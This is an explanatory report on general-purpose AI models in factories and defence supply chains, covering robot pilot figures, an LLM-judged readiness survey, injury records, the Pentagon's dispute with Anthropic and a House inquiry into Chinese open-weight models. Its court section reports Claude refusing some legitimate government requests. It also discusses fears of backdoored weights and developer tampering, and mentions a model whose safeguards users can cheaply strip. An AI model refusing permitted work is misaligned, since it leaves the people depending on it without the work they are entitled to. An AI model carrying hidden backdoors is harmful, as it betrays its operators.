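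Google DeepMind has not released the figures needed to choose between these estimates. According to 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a Chinese news report, it did not disclose the number of attempts, how long the task took or the pace of the line. The number of attempts strongly affects how precise a measured success rate is. With 48 successes in 50 attempts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 86% to over 99%. With 960 in 1,000, the range narrows to about 95% to 97%.

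Failures could also differ in their consequences. A dropped bracket delays work by a few seconds, while a wrong bracket placed in the right slot might end up in a car. Neither is likely to injure anyone, but a robot that completes every pick could still hit a passing worker. The 96% figure measures productivity, and protecting people nearby still depends on the safety functions that robot standards require.

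Success on one task is also a weak guide to success on another. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) gives the same model's success rates on other jobs as 93% for closing a toolbox lid, 75% for taking down a hanging mug and putting it on a table, and 52% for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan. The previous model scored zero on the toolbox and sweeping tasks, so the improvement is large. A plant that moved the robot from brackets to another part would still need to measure its success rate again.

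At the same time, Google DeepMind published a safety test of several hundred harmful instructions disguised as normal requests to a robot. Its Gemini 4 Argon model resisted 99.5% of them, compared with 82% for an earlier robotics model. 凤凰网 notes that the 99.5% result is for Argon, not Gemini Robotics 2.5, the model that moved the arms at Mercedes-Benz. The test covers deliberate misuse, whereas accidental errors are more likely on a sorting line.

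### An assessment of 324 robot models

*Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen, 2026) examines how ready such models are for industry more broadly than a single pilot can. It applies 149 yes-or-no criteria to 324 models that can handle objects. The criteria cover eleven areas and are based on requirements in the literature on industrial robots. They concern both the model itself and the system around it, including logs, documentation and connections to other equipment.

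Checking 324 papers against 149 criteria required 48,276 decisions, so Kube and colleagues used a language model, GPT-5.1. They gave it one paper and one criterion at a time and told it to quote its evidence and to answer no unless the paper clearly supported a yes. Each decision ran in a fresh session so that earlier answers could not influence it. The full run took more than five days.

The best model, Gemini Robotics 1.5, met 12% of the criteria, and the next four met about 11% each. It is an earlier version of the model that Google DeepMind later tried at Mercedes-Benz. Coverage was very uneven:

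| Area | Met at least one criterion, all 324 models | Met at least one, top 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptability | 76% | 100% |
| Use of data | 71% | 100% |
| Cost and integration | 7% | 46% |
| Working with people | 5% | 34% |
| Real-time performance | 5% | 32% |
| Safety and compliance | 3% | 22% |

Safety came last in both groups, although many papers discussed it. GPT-5.1 found text relevant to one criterion, reacting to hazards in real time, in 81% of the papers, but rated only one of the 324 models as meeting it.

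These scores measure what researchers documented, and a model may have abilities that its paper leaves out. A paper about a new robot model would not normally describe an emergency stop or a maintenance log, which an integrator would add later. A score of 12% therefore doesn't mean that a model is 12% ready for factory use. But an integrator who starts from the published research will find plenty about teaching a robot new tasks and very little about keeping people safe around it.

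Using a language model as a judge requires more caution than its overall agreement with expert ratings suggests. Kube and colleagues compared GPT-5.1's answers with expert ratings of three papers, and the two agreed on 96.6% of 447 decisions. But the experts answered yes only 31 times, so a judge that always answered no would have agreed on 93%. GPT-5.1 missed seven of those 31 yeses and gave eight that the experts did not, so about a quarter of its yeses were wrong by the experts' standard.

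Kube and colleagues call the scores a cautious lower bound, because GPT-5.1 was more likely to miss a yes than to mark a no as a yes. On these three papers the errors nearly cancelled out, with 32 yeses from GPT-5.1 and 31 from the experts, so the totals may be about right rather than too low. The broad pattern is more trustworthy than any single score, because correcting errors of this size would not raise safety from 3% to anywhere near the 76% for adaptability.

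Kube and Hadwiger work in factory automation at Siemens, one of the largest makers of PLCs, and Meisen is at the University of Wuppertal. People at Siemens know what factories ask for, but the company also sells much of the equipment that would surround a robot model, so it could benefit from the conclusion that a model alone is not enough. The paper's appendix lists the criteria, so another group could repeat the assessment with different judges.

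### Language models in a simulated humanoid

Progress since then has been fast. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) reports a November test in which language models controlled a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a head camera. For each of ten household and light industrial tasks, a model had five practice attempts and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then made ten scored attempts in scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts.

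OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Astra succeeded in every attempt to fit a part onto a cart brought by a conveyor, the task closest to factory work. But all the models together put only five dishes in the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and no laundry in the washing machine.

With ten successes in ten attempts, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 26%, at 95% confidence. A conveyor attempt counts as a success if the part is fully seated and the hand is open at the end. This criterion doesn't cover how hard the robot pushed or what its elbow passed on the way, which a safety engineer would ask about first. The 61% and 12% figures measure different things, because Artificial Analysis tested whether general language models can do the work, while Kube and colleagues looked for evidence on which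 an industrial user could rely.

The skill scores in older surveys are likely to become outdated quickly. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), by Playground, a company that evaluates robot models, tracks the share of tasks on five benchmarks that the best system completes in at least four out of five attempts. That share rose from 25% to 43% in three months, after rising eight percentage points in the previous year. General language models now hold the top two places in Playground's index, ahead of systems designed for robots, though most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

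Kube and colleagues found that researchers' priorities barely changed from year to year while the number of papers grew sharply. Newer models could therefore be far more skilled while their safety remains just as poorly documented.

A model's skill also depends on how it is connected to the robot. Anthropic found that language models mostly failed when they had to control the joints directly, but could complete real navigation and handling tasks when they supervised a controller already trained for movement. The integrator usually chooses between these setups, so two integrators could use the same model and build robots with very different failure rates, neither of which would appear in the developer's test results.

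### Military logistics, shipyards and munitions plants

Armed forces announce their AI projects more readily than their suppliers do, but rarely specify what a general-purpose model contributes. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a site that gives about three million military, civilian and contractor staff access to commercial chatbots, beginning with Google's Gemini. A supply officer can use it to summarise a maintenance manual or draft an order for parts, but the fact that staff have access is weak evidence of how many use it for such tasks.

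In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, gave Scale AI a prototype contract for Thunderforge, a system in which AI agents help staff plan operations and allocate resources across a region. The Defense Logistics Agency, which buys fuel, food and spare parts for the US forces, has used dozens of AI models to forecast demand and flag risky suppliers. Many of these are statistical tools trained for one job, so a count of "AI in military logistics" mixes them with language models, which fail in different ways. Either type may lead to an order for too few bearings, but a language model may also generate a part number that does not exist.

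The best-documented case in arms production is Ship OS, a US Navy shipbuilding programme that brings Palantir's data and AI software to shipyards and their suppliers, starting with submarines. The Navy announced in December 2025 that it would spend $448 million on it. According to the Navy, a pilot at the submarine builder Electric Boat cut schedule planning from 160 hours of manual work to less than ten minutes, and material reviews at Portsmouth Naval Shipyard went from taking weeks to less than an hour.

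Palantir's platform can connect language models to a company's records, but the Navy did not separate the models' contribution from that of ordinary databases and scheduling software. The Navy reported time savings but no error rates. The lack of error rates is tolerable for schedules, because a foreman will notice a plan that puts two crews in the same compartment. Material reviews need more care, because if the software helps clear an unsuitable valve in an hour rather than weeks, people at the yard have less time to question it.

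There is less evidence from munitions plants. The US Army opened a highly automated plant for 155 mm shell bodies in Mesquite, Texas, in 2024, but that kind of automation predates general-purpose models by decades and does not show that a plant uses one. Public contract documents do not appear to describe a language model choosing machine settings in a munitions plant. A contract for shell bodies specifies steel, dimensions and delivery dates, but not normally the software on a subcontractor's lathe. A shop like the one in Ohio could therefore have used a chat interface for a year without it appearing in any public record.

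### Injuries and accident records

There appears to be no publicly documented case in which investigators attributed a worker's injury to a general-purpose model controlling industrial equipment. The AI Incident Database, a public collection with well over a thousand entries, does include deaths caused by industrial robots. In 2015 a conventional robot at a Volkswagen plant in Germany crushed a contractor who was helping to install it. In 2023 another conventional robot, at a vegetable-packing plant in South Korea, crushed a man who was inspecting it, apparently after misidentifying him as a box of peppers.

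The database relies mainly on news reports, so it has the same gap as the supply-chain maps. A broken wrist in a small machine shop is much less likely to make international news than a death at Volkswagen.

Official accident records cover far more injuries but were not designed to identify software. In the United States, an employer must report a death to OSHA within eight hours, and an amputation, the loss of an eye or a hospital admission within 24 hours. On the standard injury form, the employer records what the worker was doing, what happened, and which object or substance directly caused the harm. If a loose workpiece flew out of the lathe at the machining cell, the employer would enter "steel pump housing" as the object, and the form has no question about who or what had set the clamp.

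European statistics have a similar limitation. They cover accidents that keep someone off work for more than three days and classify each by what went wrong and what equipment was involved. An official would probably record the flying workpiece as a loss of control of a machine, whether the cause was a worn clamp or a worker's typing error.

Researchers can sometimes identify a cause from the written descriptions. Larry Layne of NIOSH, the US institute for workplace safety research, searched death records for words connected with robots and found 41 robot-related deaths between 1992 and 2017. This worked because a robot is hard to overlook, so whoever described the accident would probably mention it. If a model had changed a number in a PLC twenty minutes before the accident, nobody at the scene could see that. The investigator would have to suspect the setting, find out that it had changed,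 and trace the change to the chat interface, but many PLCs keep no history of earlier values.

Near misses are rarely reported to OSHA. If a guard stops the workpiece and nobody is hurt, the employer usually has no duty to report the incident, even though the model made the same mistake as in a case where someone is injured.

The absence of known injuries is therefore only weak evidence of safety. As a rough illustration, suppose models could change the settings of 1,000 machines for a year and no injury was attributed to the models. If investigators always recognised the cause, the true rate would probably be below three injuries per 1,000 machines a year, at 95% confidence. If they recognised one case in ten, the rate could be as high as 30. Neither the actual number of machines nor the share of cases in which investigators recognise the cause is known.

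The integrator could cheaply improve the record at its own machine by having the interface log every change in a file that neither the model nor the worker can edit. Each entry would include the worker's words, the old and new values, the time, and the pressure that the PLC reported afterwards. An inspector who found a loose workpiece could then see within minutes whether the chat interface had set the clamp. The shop could also count how often workers reversed a change straight after the model made it, which could reveal the model's mistakes before anyone was hurt.

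## Two cases of governments trying to trace or remove models

In 2026, two parts of the US government tried to find particular models inside American companies' products. The Pentagon ordered its staff and contractors to remove Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose model. Two committees of the House of Representatives investigated companies that use Chinese open-weight models. The companies had to find the model, remove it and replace it, which is much of what a machine shop would have to do if a developer announced a dangerous fault, although neither effort began with an accident or concerned factories in particular.

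### The dispute over Claude's use restrictions

Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts of the Pentagon case in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025, the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through partner companies' platforms. Contractors also built Claude into products for the government or used it to make those products.

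In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its use restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. One of its reasons was reliability. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given what a mistake might cost. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns understandable but would not let a supplier have a veto over the department. The dispute then escalated within ten days:

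- 24 February 2026: Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.
- 26 February: Anthropic publicly refused.
- 27 February: President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months to phase it out at agencies such as the Pentagon. Hegseth announced the designation and barred all companies that do business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic".
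- 3 March: Hegseth signed the formal designation, which Anthropic received the next day.
- 5 March: The Pentagon's Chief Information Officer gave its components 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks. (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) dates this order to 6 March.)

The removal order also applied to contractors, and officials were to write the prohibition into current and future contracts. A contractor that accepts such a term in effect certifies that it does not use Claude for the work. But the scope of that certification was unclear because official statements differed. Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that the Justice Department's position in court was far narrower than Hegseth's announcement.

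| Statement | What a contractor had to give up |
|---|---|
| Hegseth's announcement of 27 February | All business with Anthropic, even for civilian work |
| Formal designation of 3 March | Anthropic as a supplier or subcontractor for national security systems |
| Removal order of 5 March | Anthropic's products under all defence contracts |
| Justice Department in court, on the formal designation | Anthropic as a formal subcontractor on a Pentagon contract, but not Claude under a general licence as a tool for writing software |

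If the shop in Ohio had paid for access to Claude instead of using an open-weight model, Hegseth's announcement would have required it to cancel its subscription, even if it used Claude only for pump housings. The regulations for the formal designation would probably have let it keep using Claude, even for the shell bodies, because they exclude equipment that a contractor acquires incidentally to a contract. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute supported the ban on all business with Anthropic. By then, law firms had warned contractors to reconsider their relationship with the company.

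### Two statutes and two courts

Hegseth based the designation on two procurement-security laws. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an article from a technology trade group that is critical of the Pentagon, explains that this produced two lawsuits because only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, can hear challenges under the newer law.

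| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defence act passed in 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose conduct creates the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in Northern California | D.C. Circuit, No. 26-1049 |
| Early ruling | Injunction for Anthropic, 26 March | Refusal to suspend the exclusion, 8 April |
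| Main ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the Pentagon, 2–1, 25 September |

Judge Lin's injunction blocked the designation under section 3252 and the orders of 27 February, but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier by ordinary means. In August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She read section 3252 as a defence against covert sabotage, whereas Anthropic had openly insisted on contract terms. She also found that officials had punished the company for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, the official who wrote the risk assessment emailed Amodei that a deal was "very close".

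That four-page assessment by Under Secretary Emil Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic gave evidence that it could not, because a deployed model does not change, the company cannot access it, and a new version has to replace the old one completely. Pentagon staff and cloud providers test each version before use. The government did not dispute this and argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with a future version before delivery.

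That worry is technically reasonable, since no test can cover every request. But the government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so the worry is a good reason to test every supplier's models. It is a reason to exclude Anthropic only if Anthropic is more likely than other suppliers to tamper, and Judge Lin found no evidence of that beyond the public quarrel.

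The D.C. Circuit gave the Pentagon's judgement much more weight. In April, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against judicial management of military AI procurement during an active conflict. In September, Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that a supplier can be a supply-chain risk under section 4713 without bad intent. They read "manipulate", a verb in the law's definition, to mean skilfully controlling something, whatever the motive. They found that the Pentagon had acted over a contract term it considered essential and that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to object.

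The majority also relied on how Claude behaves, noting that Anthropic builds restrictions into the model and that these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Judge Lin described one such case, in which the ordinary commercial version refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem. The two accounts are compatible, since a developer can train a model before delivery to refuse certain tasks and still have no control over it afterwards.

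A model that refuses a legitimate command halfway through a job causes a problem for the people depending on it, whatever the developer intended. From an engineer's point of view, this is the strongest part of the Pentagon's case. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, makes a similar argument for the America First Policy Institute, objecting that Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. An engineer would normally respond to that uncertainty by testing for refusals and keeping a fallback. Excluding one supplier also removes its model's refusals, but the replacement may refuse different commands.

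Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, concluding from the wording and history of the 2018 law that Congress had meant it for "nefarious actors" who use deception. She pointed out that, on the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk simply by being willing and able to enforce restrictions that the Pentagon considers unreasonable. A developer that could lose all its defence business by insisting on a restriction has a reason not to set one, even if the restriction would warn that its model is unreliable for a task.

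The two courts conflict over whether officials retaliated against Anthropic and whether they gave it a fair hearing, but not over what counts as a supply-chain risk, because they interpreted different statutes. On 13 October, Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case. The exclusion under section 4713 was therefore still in force going into December, even though Anthropic had won under section 3252.

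### Finding and removing Claude

Government offices could cut off chat accounts quickly. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude on the day of Trump's announcement, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models from its systems by the end of the following week. The Department of Homeland Security planned firewall blocks. At the Department of Health and Human Services, officials told staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives", which suggests the department did not yet have a full list of its dependencies.

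Contractors with Claude inside their products had a harder job. Trade associations told Judge Lin's court that their members had no clear guidance on products containing "Anthropic-assisted work product", and that some would have to re-engineer what they sold to the government. The associations supported Anthropic, so they had a reason to stress the difficulty, but the problem they describe is plausible. If a product sends requests to Claude while it runs, an engineer can usually find the connection by searching the code for the service's address or access key. But code that Claude helped write, such as a control program, may contain no sign of its origin, and it would keep running after the contractor had cancelled every account.

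A search tool could not determine whether the contractor had to remove that code. Under the Justice Department's reading of the section 3252 designation, code written under a general licence could stay. A contractor that read the removal order more broadly might have rewritten a working program and risked adding a fault.

The 180 days were a deadline, so they don't show how long removal takes. The deadline would have fallen on 1 September, but Judge Lin issued an injunction three weeks after the order. The Pentagon began removing Claude, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. Meanwhile, other parts of the government discussed working with Anthropic on its newer Mythos model, and news reports in April said the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, was already deploying it. There appears to be no public completion date for the removal of Claude, and no public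 total for what the Pentagon or its contractors spent.

The available figures mostly concern Anthropic's losses. The company estimated that the full restrictions would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars and its revenue from defence-related customers by 50% to 100%. More than a hundred business customers contacted it with doubts. One partner, which had been paying Anthropic millions of dollars a year, switched to a competing model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. These figures do not show how many hours engineers spent looking for Claude or retesting products without it.

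After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome suggested in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* that contractors consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. A firm without good records may well find it cheaper to drop a supplier everywhere than to prove which products do not contain the supplier's model. But it would lose useful tools along with the ones it had to remove, and it could still miss a copy inside a subcontractor's product.

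### The House inquiry into Chinese open-weight models

The House inquiry began in April 2026 under two Republican chairmen, John Moolenaar of the Select Committee on China and Andrew Garbarino of the Homeland Security Committee. They wrote first to Airbnb and to Anysphere, which makes the Cursor programming tool, according to the Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026). Airbnb had said publicly that it used Alibaba's Qwen because it was "fast and cheap". Cursor's Composer 2 model was reportedly built on an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, a Beijing company.

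In July, DoorDash co-founder Andy Fang wrote online that the food delivery company's code-review system sent simpler work to Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and harder work to Anthropic's Fable 5, as HaystackID recounts. The chairmen wrote to DoorDash 25 days later. They asked it to provide, by 14 August, a list of every Chinese model it used and all its safety tests of those models, according to 观察者网's *给特朗普送外卖的公司用中国AI，美议员忍不了* (2026), a Chinese news report.

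The committees therefore started with companies whose use of Chinese models was already public. Like Cen and colleagues' supply-chain map, this method would miss most small integrators.

The committees' joint report, which the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published on 20 November, came after seven months of document requests, briefings and closed meetings. It contains more detail than a researcher could have found from outside. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) gives some of the figures:

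| Company | Use of Chinese models |
|---|---|
| Airbnb | Customised Qwen models on US servers. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. |
| DoorDash | 25 Chinese model families approved and deployed, each with computing and operating costs of at least $5,000. Engineers had downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers. |

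Neither company had paid a Chinese developer or signed a commercial agreement with one, so an auditor looking for invoices would have found nothing. Monitoring for traffic to China would probably have missed the Airbnb models, which run in the United States. DoorDash's $5,000 threshold is sensible for a large company, but the model at the machining cell runs on one computer and might cost too little to appear on a similar list.

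The chairmen point out that a model's name is not a reliable guide either, because users can rename the models they adapt. In *Two Loops*, a paper for a US government commission on China, Luong (2026) counts more than 100,000 models derived from Qwen on Hugging Face. An integrator that used Cursor to write its interface might have depended on a Chinese model without downloading one.

DoorDash estimated that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take six months. This is the most useful figure from either case, although it is the company's own forecast for a single model. The Pentagon allowed about the same amount of time for removing Claude from all its systems.

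### Evidence of harm and evidence of dependence

The chairmen compare Chinese models to Huawei's telecommunications equipment. A House committee warned about Huawei in 2012, but small and rural carriers kept buying its equipment because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The comparison is mainly about dependence, and there is much less evidence that Chinese models have harmed the companies using them.

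The most concrete incident is a series of break-ins at South Korean banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October. The attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. The threat came from someone using a model against the banks, not from a faulty model they had installed, so a ban on DeepSeek in American products would not have stopped the attacker. Such a ban would also not address the chairmen's warning about a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, whose safeguards a user can remove for a few thousand dollars in computing. Both cases are good reasons to improve a factory's network security, whichever model the factory uses.

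A hidden flaw planted in a model's weights would directly endanger the companies that run it. 观察者网, a Chinese outlet critical of the inquiry, says that American critics fear such "back doors" but that no evidence so far suggests they are widespread. The chairmen are also cautious in their public finding that a model's behaviour and security can differ in ways that ordinary tests may miss. This applies to models from any country. The committees also have a classified annex, so they may hold evidence that the public cannot assess.

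Dependence is easier to document but less urgent for a factory. The chairmen report that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. Either change would matter to a company that wants every new version, but an integrator that froze a model two years ago could keep running it.

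Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, summarises the main recommendations. The chairmen want the government to:

- support American open-weight models;
- set a standard for recording where models come from, and create AI bills of materials;
- bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure;
- evaluate Chinese models systematically.

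The proposed ban would be much broader than section 1532, which so far covers DeepSeek and High Flyer. It might also apply to subcontractors that make parts, depending on how Congress defined contract work. Of the recommendations, systematic evaluation is the most likely to find a dangerous fault, but limiting it to Chinese models would miss an American model that confuses bar with pounds per square inch.

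The companies' objections are mostly about cost and choice. A DoorDash spokesperson said the company supported American leadership in AI but wanted the technology to benefit the wider economy, not only the largest firms. Chinese industry experts quoted in *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash on use of Chinese AI* (2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, called the inquiry political and predicted higher costs for American companies and consumers. These experts have an obvious interest in the outcome, but the chairmen partly agree with them about cost. The chairmen found that American developers offered no open-weight alternative with the same combination of price, performance and flexibility.

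Mark Montgomery, a cybersecurity expert at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, defends the inquiry, arguing that companies and utilities will ignore security and safety to save money up front. Some will, but the DoorDash case is more mixed. In DoorDash's own tests, the combination of Kimi and Fable reviewed code better and more cheaply than the Anthropic models the company had used before.

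### Cutting off access and recalling copies

How much control a developer or government has over a model depends on where the model runs. Claude Gov shares features of hosted and downloaded models, because its weights were never public but Anthropic could not switch it off.

| | Service on the developer's servers | Model installed for one customer, such as Claude Gov | Downloaded open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
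| Can the developer stop it? | Yes, for everyone at once | It can withhold new versions | No |
| How can a government stop it? | By ordering the developer to act | By ordering the customer to act | By finding and ordering each user |
| Who knows where it runs? | The developer or host knows the accounts | The developer, the customer and the contractors between them | Often only the user |
| What remains afterwards? | Work already done with the model | That work, and the installed copy until someone deletes it | That work, and every copy and derivative |

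Anthropic demonstrated the first kind of control in June, when it disabled Fable for everyone within hours of the Commerce Department's letter. If a developer found that a hosted model was setting dangerous pressures, it could stop the model just as quickly, without knowing which factories used it. But a sudden stop can also be dangerous if a machine loses its interface in the middle of a job, so someone has to design and test a safe way for the machine to carry on or stop before that happens.

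Both cases are limited as tests of safety oversight because they were political. Officials chose the models for their developers' conduct or nationality, so the cases do not show whether an authority would notice a dangerous fault or act on it. The companies' accounts may also be unreliable, since those that opposed removal could gain by describing it as difficult, and a company facing a congressional committee might want to appear less dependent on the models than it was. The evidence about record-keeping is more useful, because a firm needs the same list of models whether a politician or a safety engineer orders the removal. If large companies took months to document their models under pressure from Congress, smaller ones will probably not manage it in a day.

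### Replacing the model at the machining cell

Suppose the shop in Ohio learns that its open-weight model is derived from Qwen, and that a new law will bar such models from federal contract work in 180 days. The shop can keep using the interface to make shell bodies while the integrator fine-tunes an American model and tests it on the lathe. TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* (2026) recommends that companies keep a model inventory and a tested replacement plan for such situations.

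If the shop learns instead that the model confuses units of pressure, the same timetable would be dangerous. The shop should switch off the interface at once and find a replacement later. This takes a minute if the ordinary control panel still works and the workers remember how to use it, but it could stop production for weeks if the shop has removed the panel or hired people who have only ever typed requests.

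Either way, the integrator has to test the replacement on the lathe. Under a deadline like the Pentagon's 180 days, the integrator might be tempted to install an approved model at the last minute and skip the tests.
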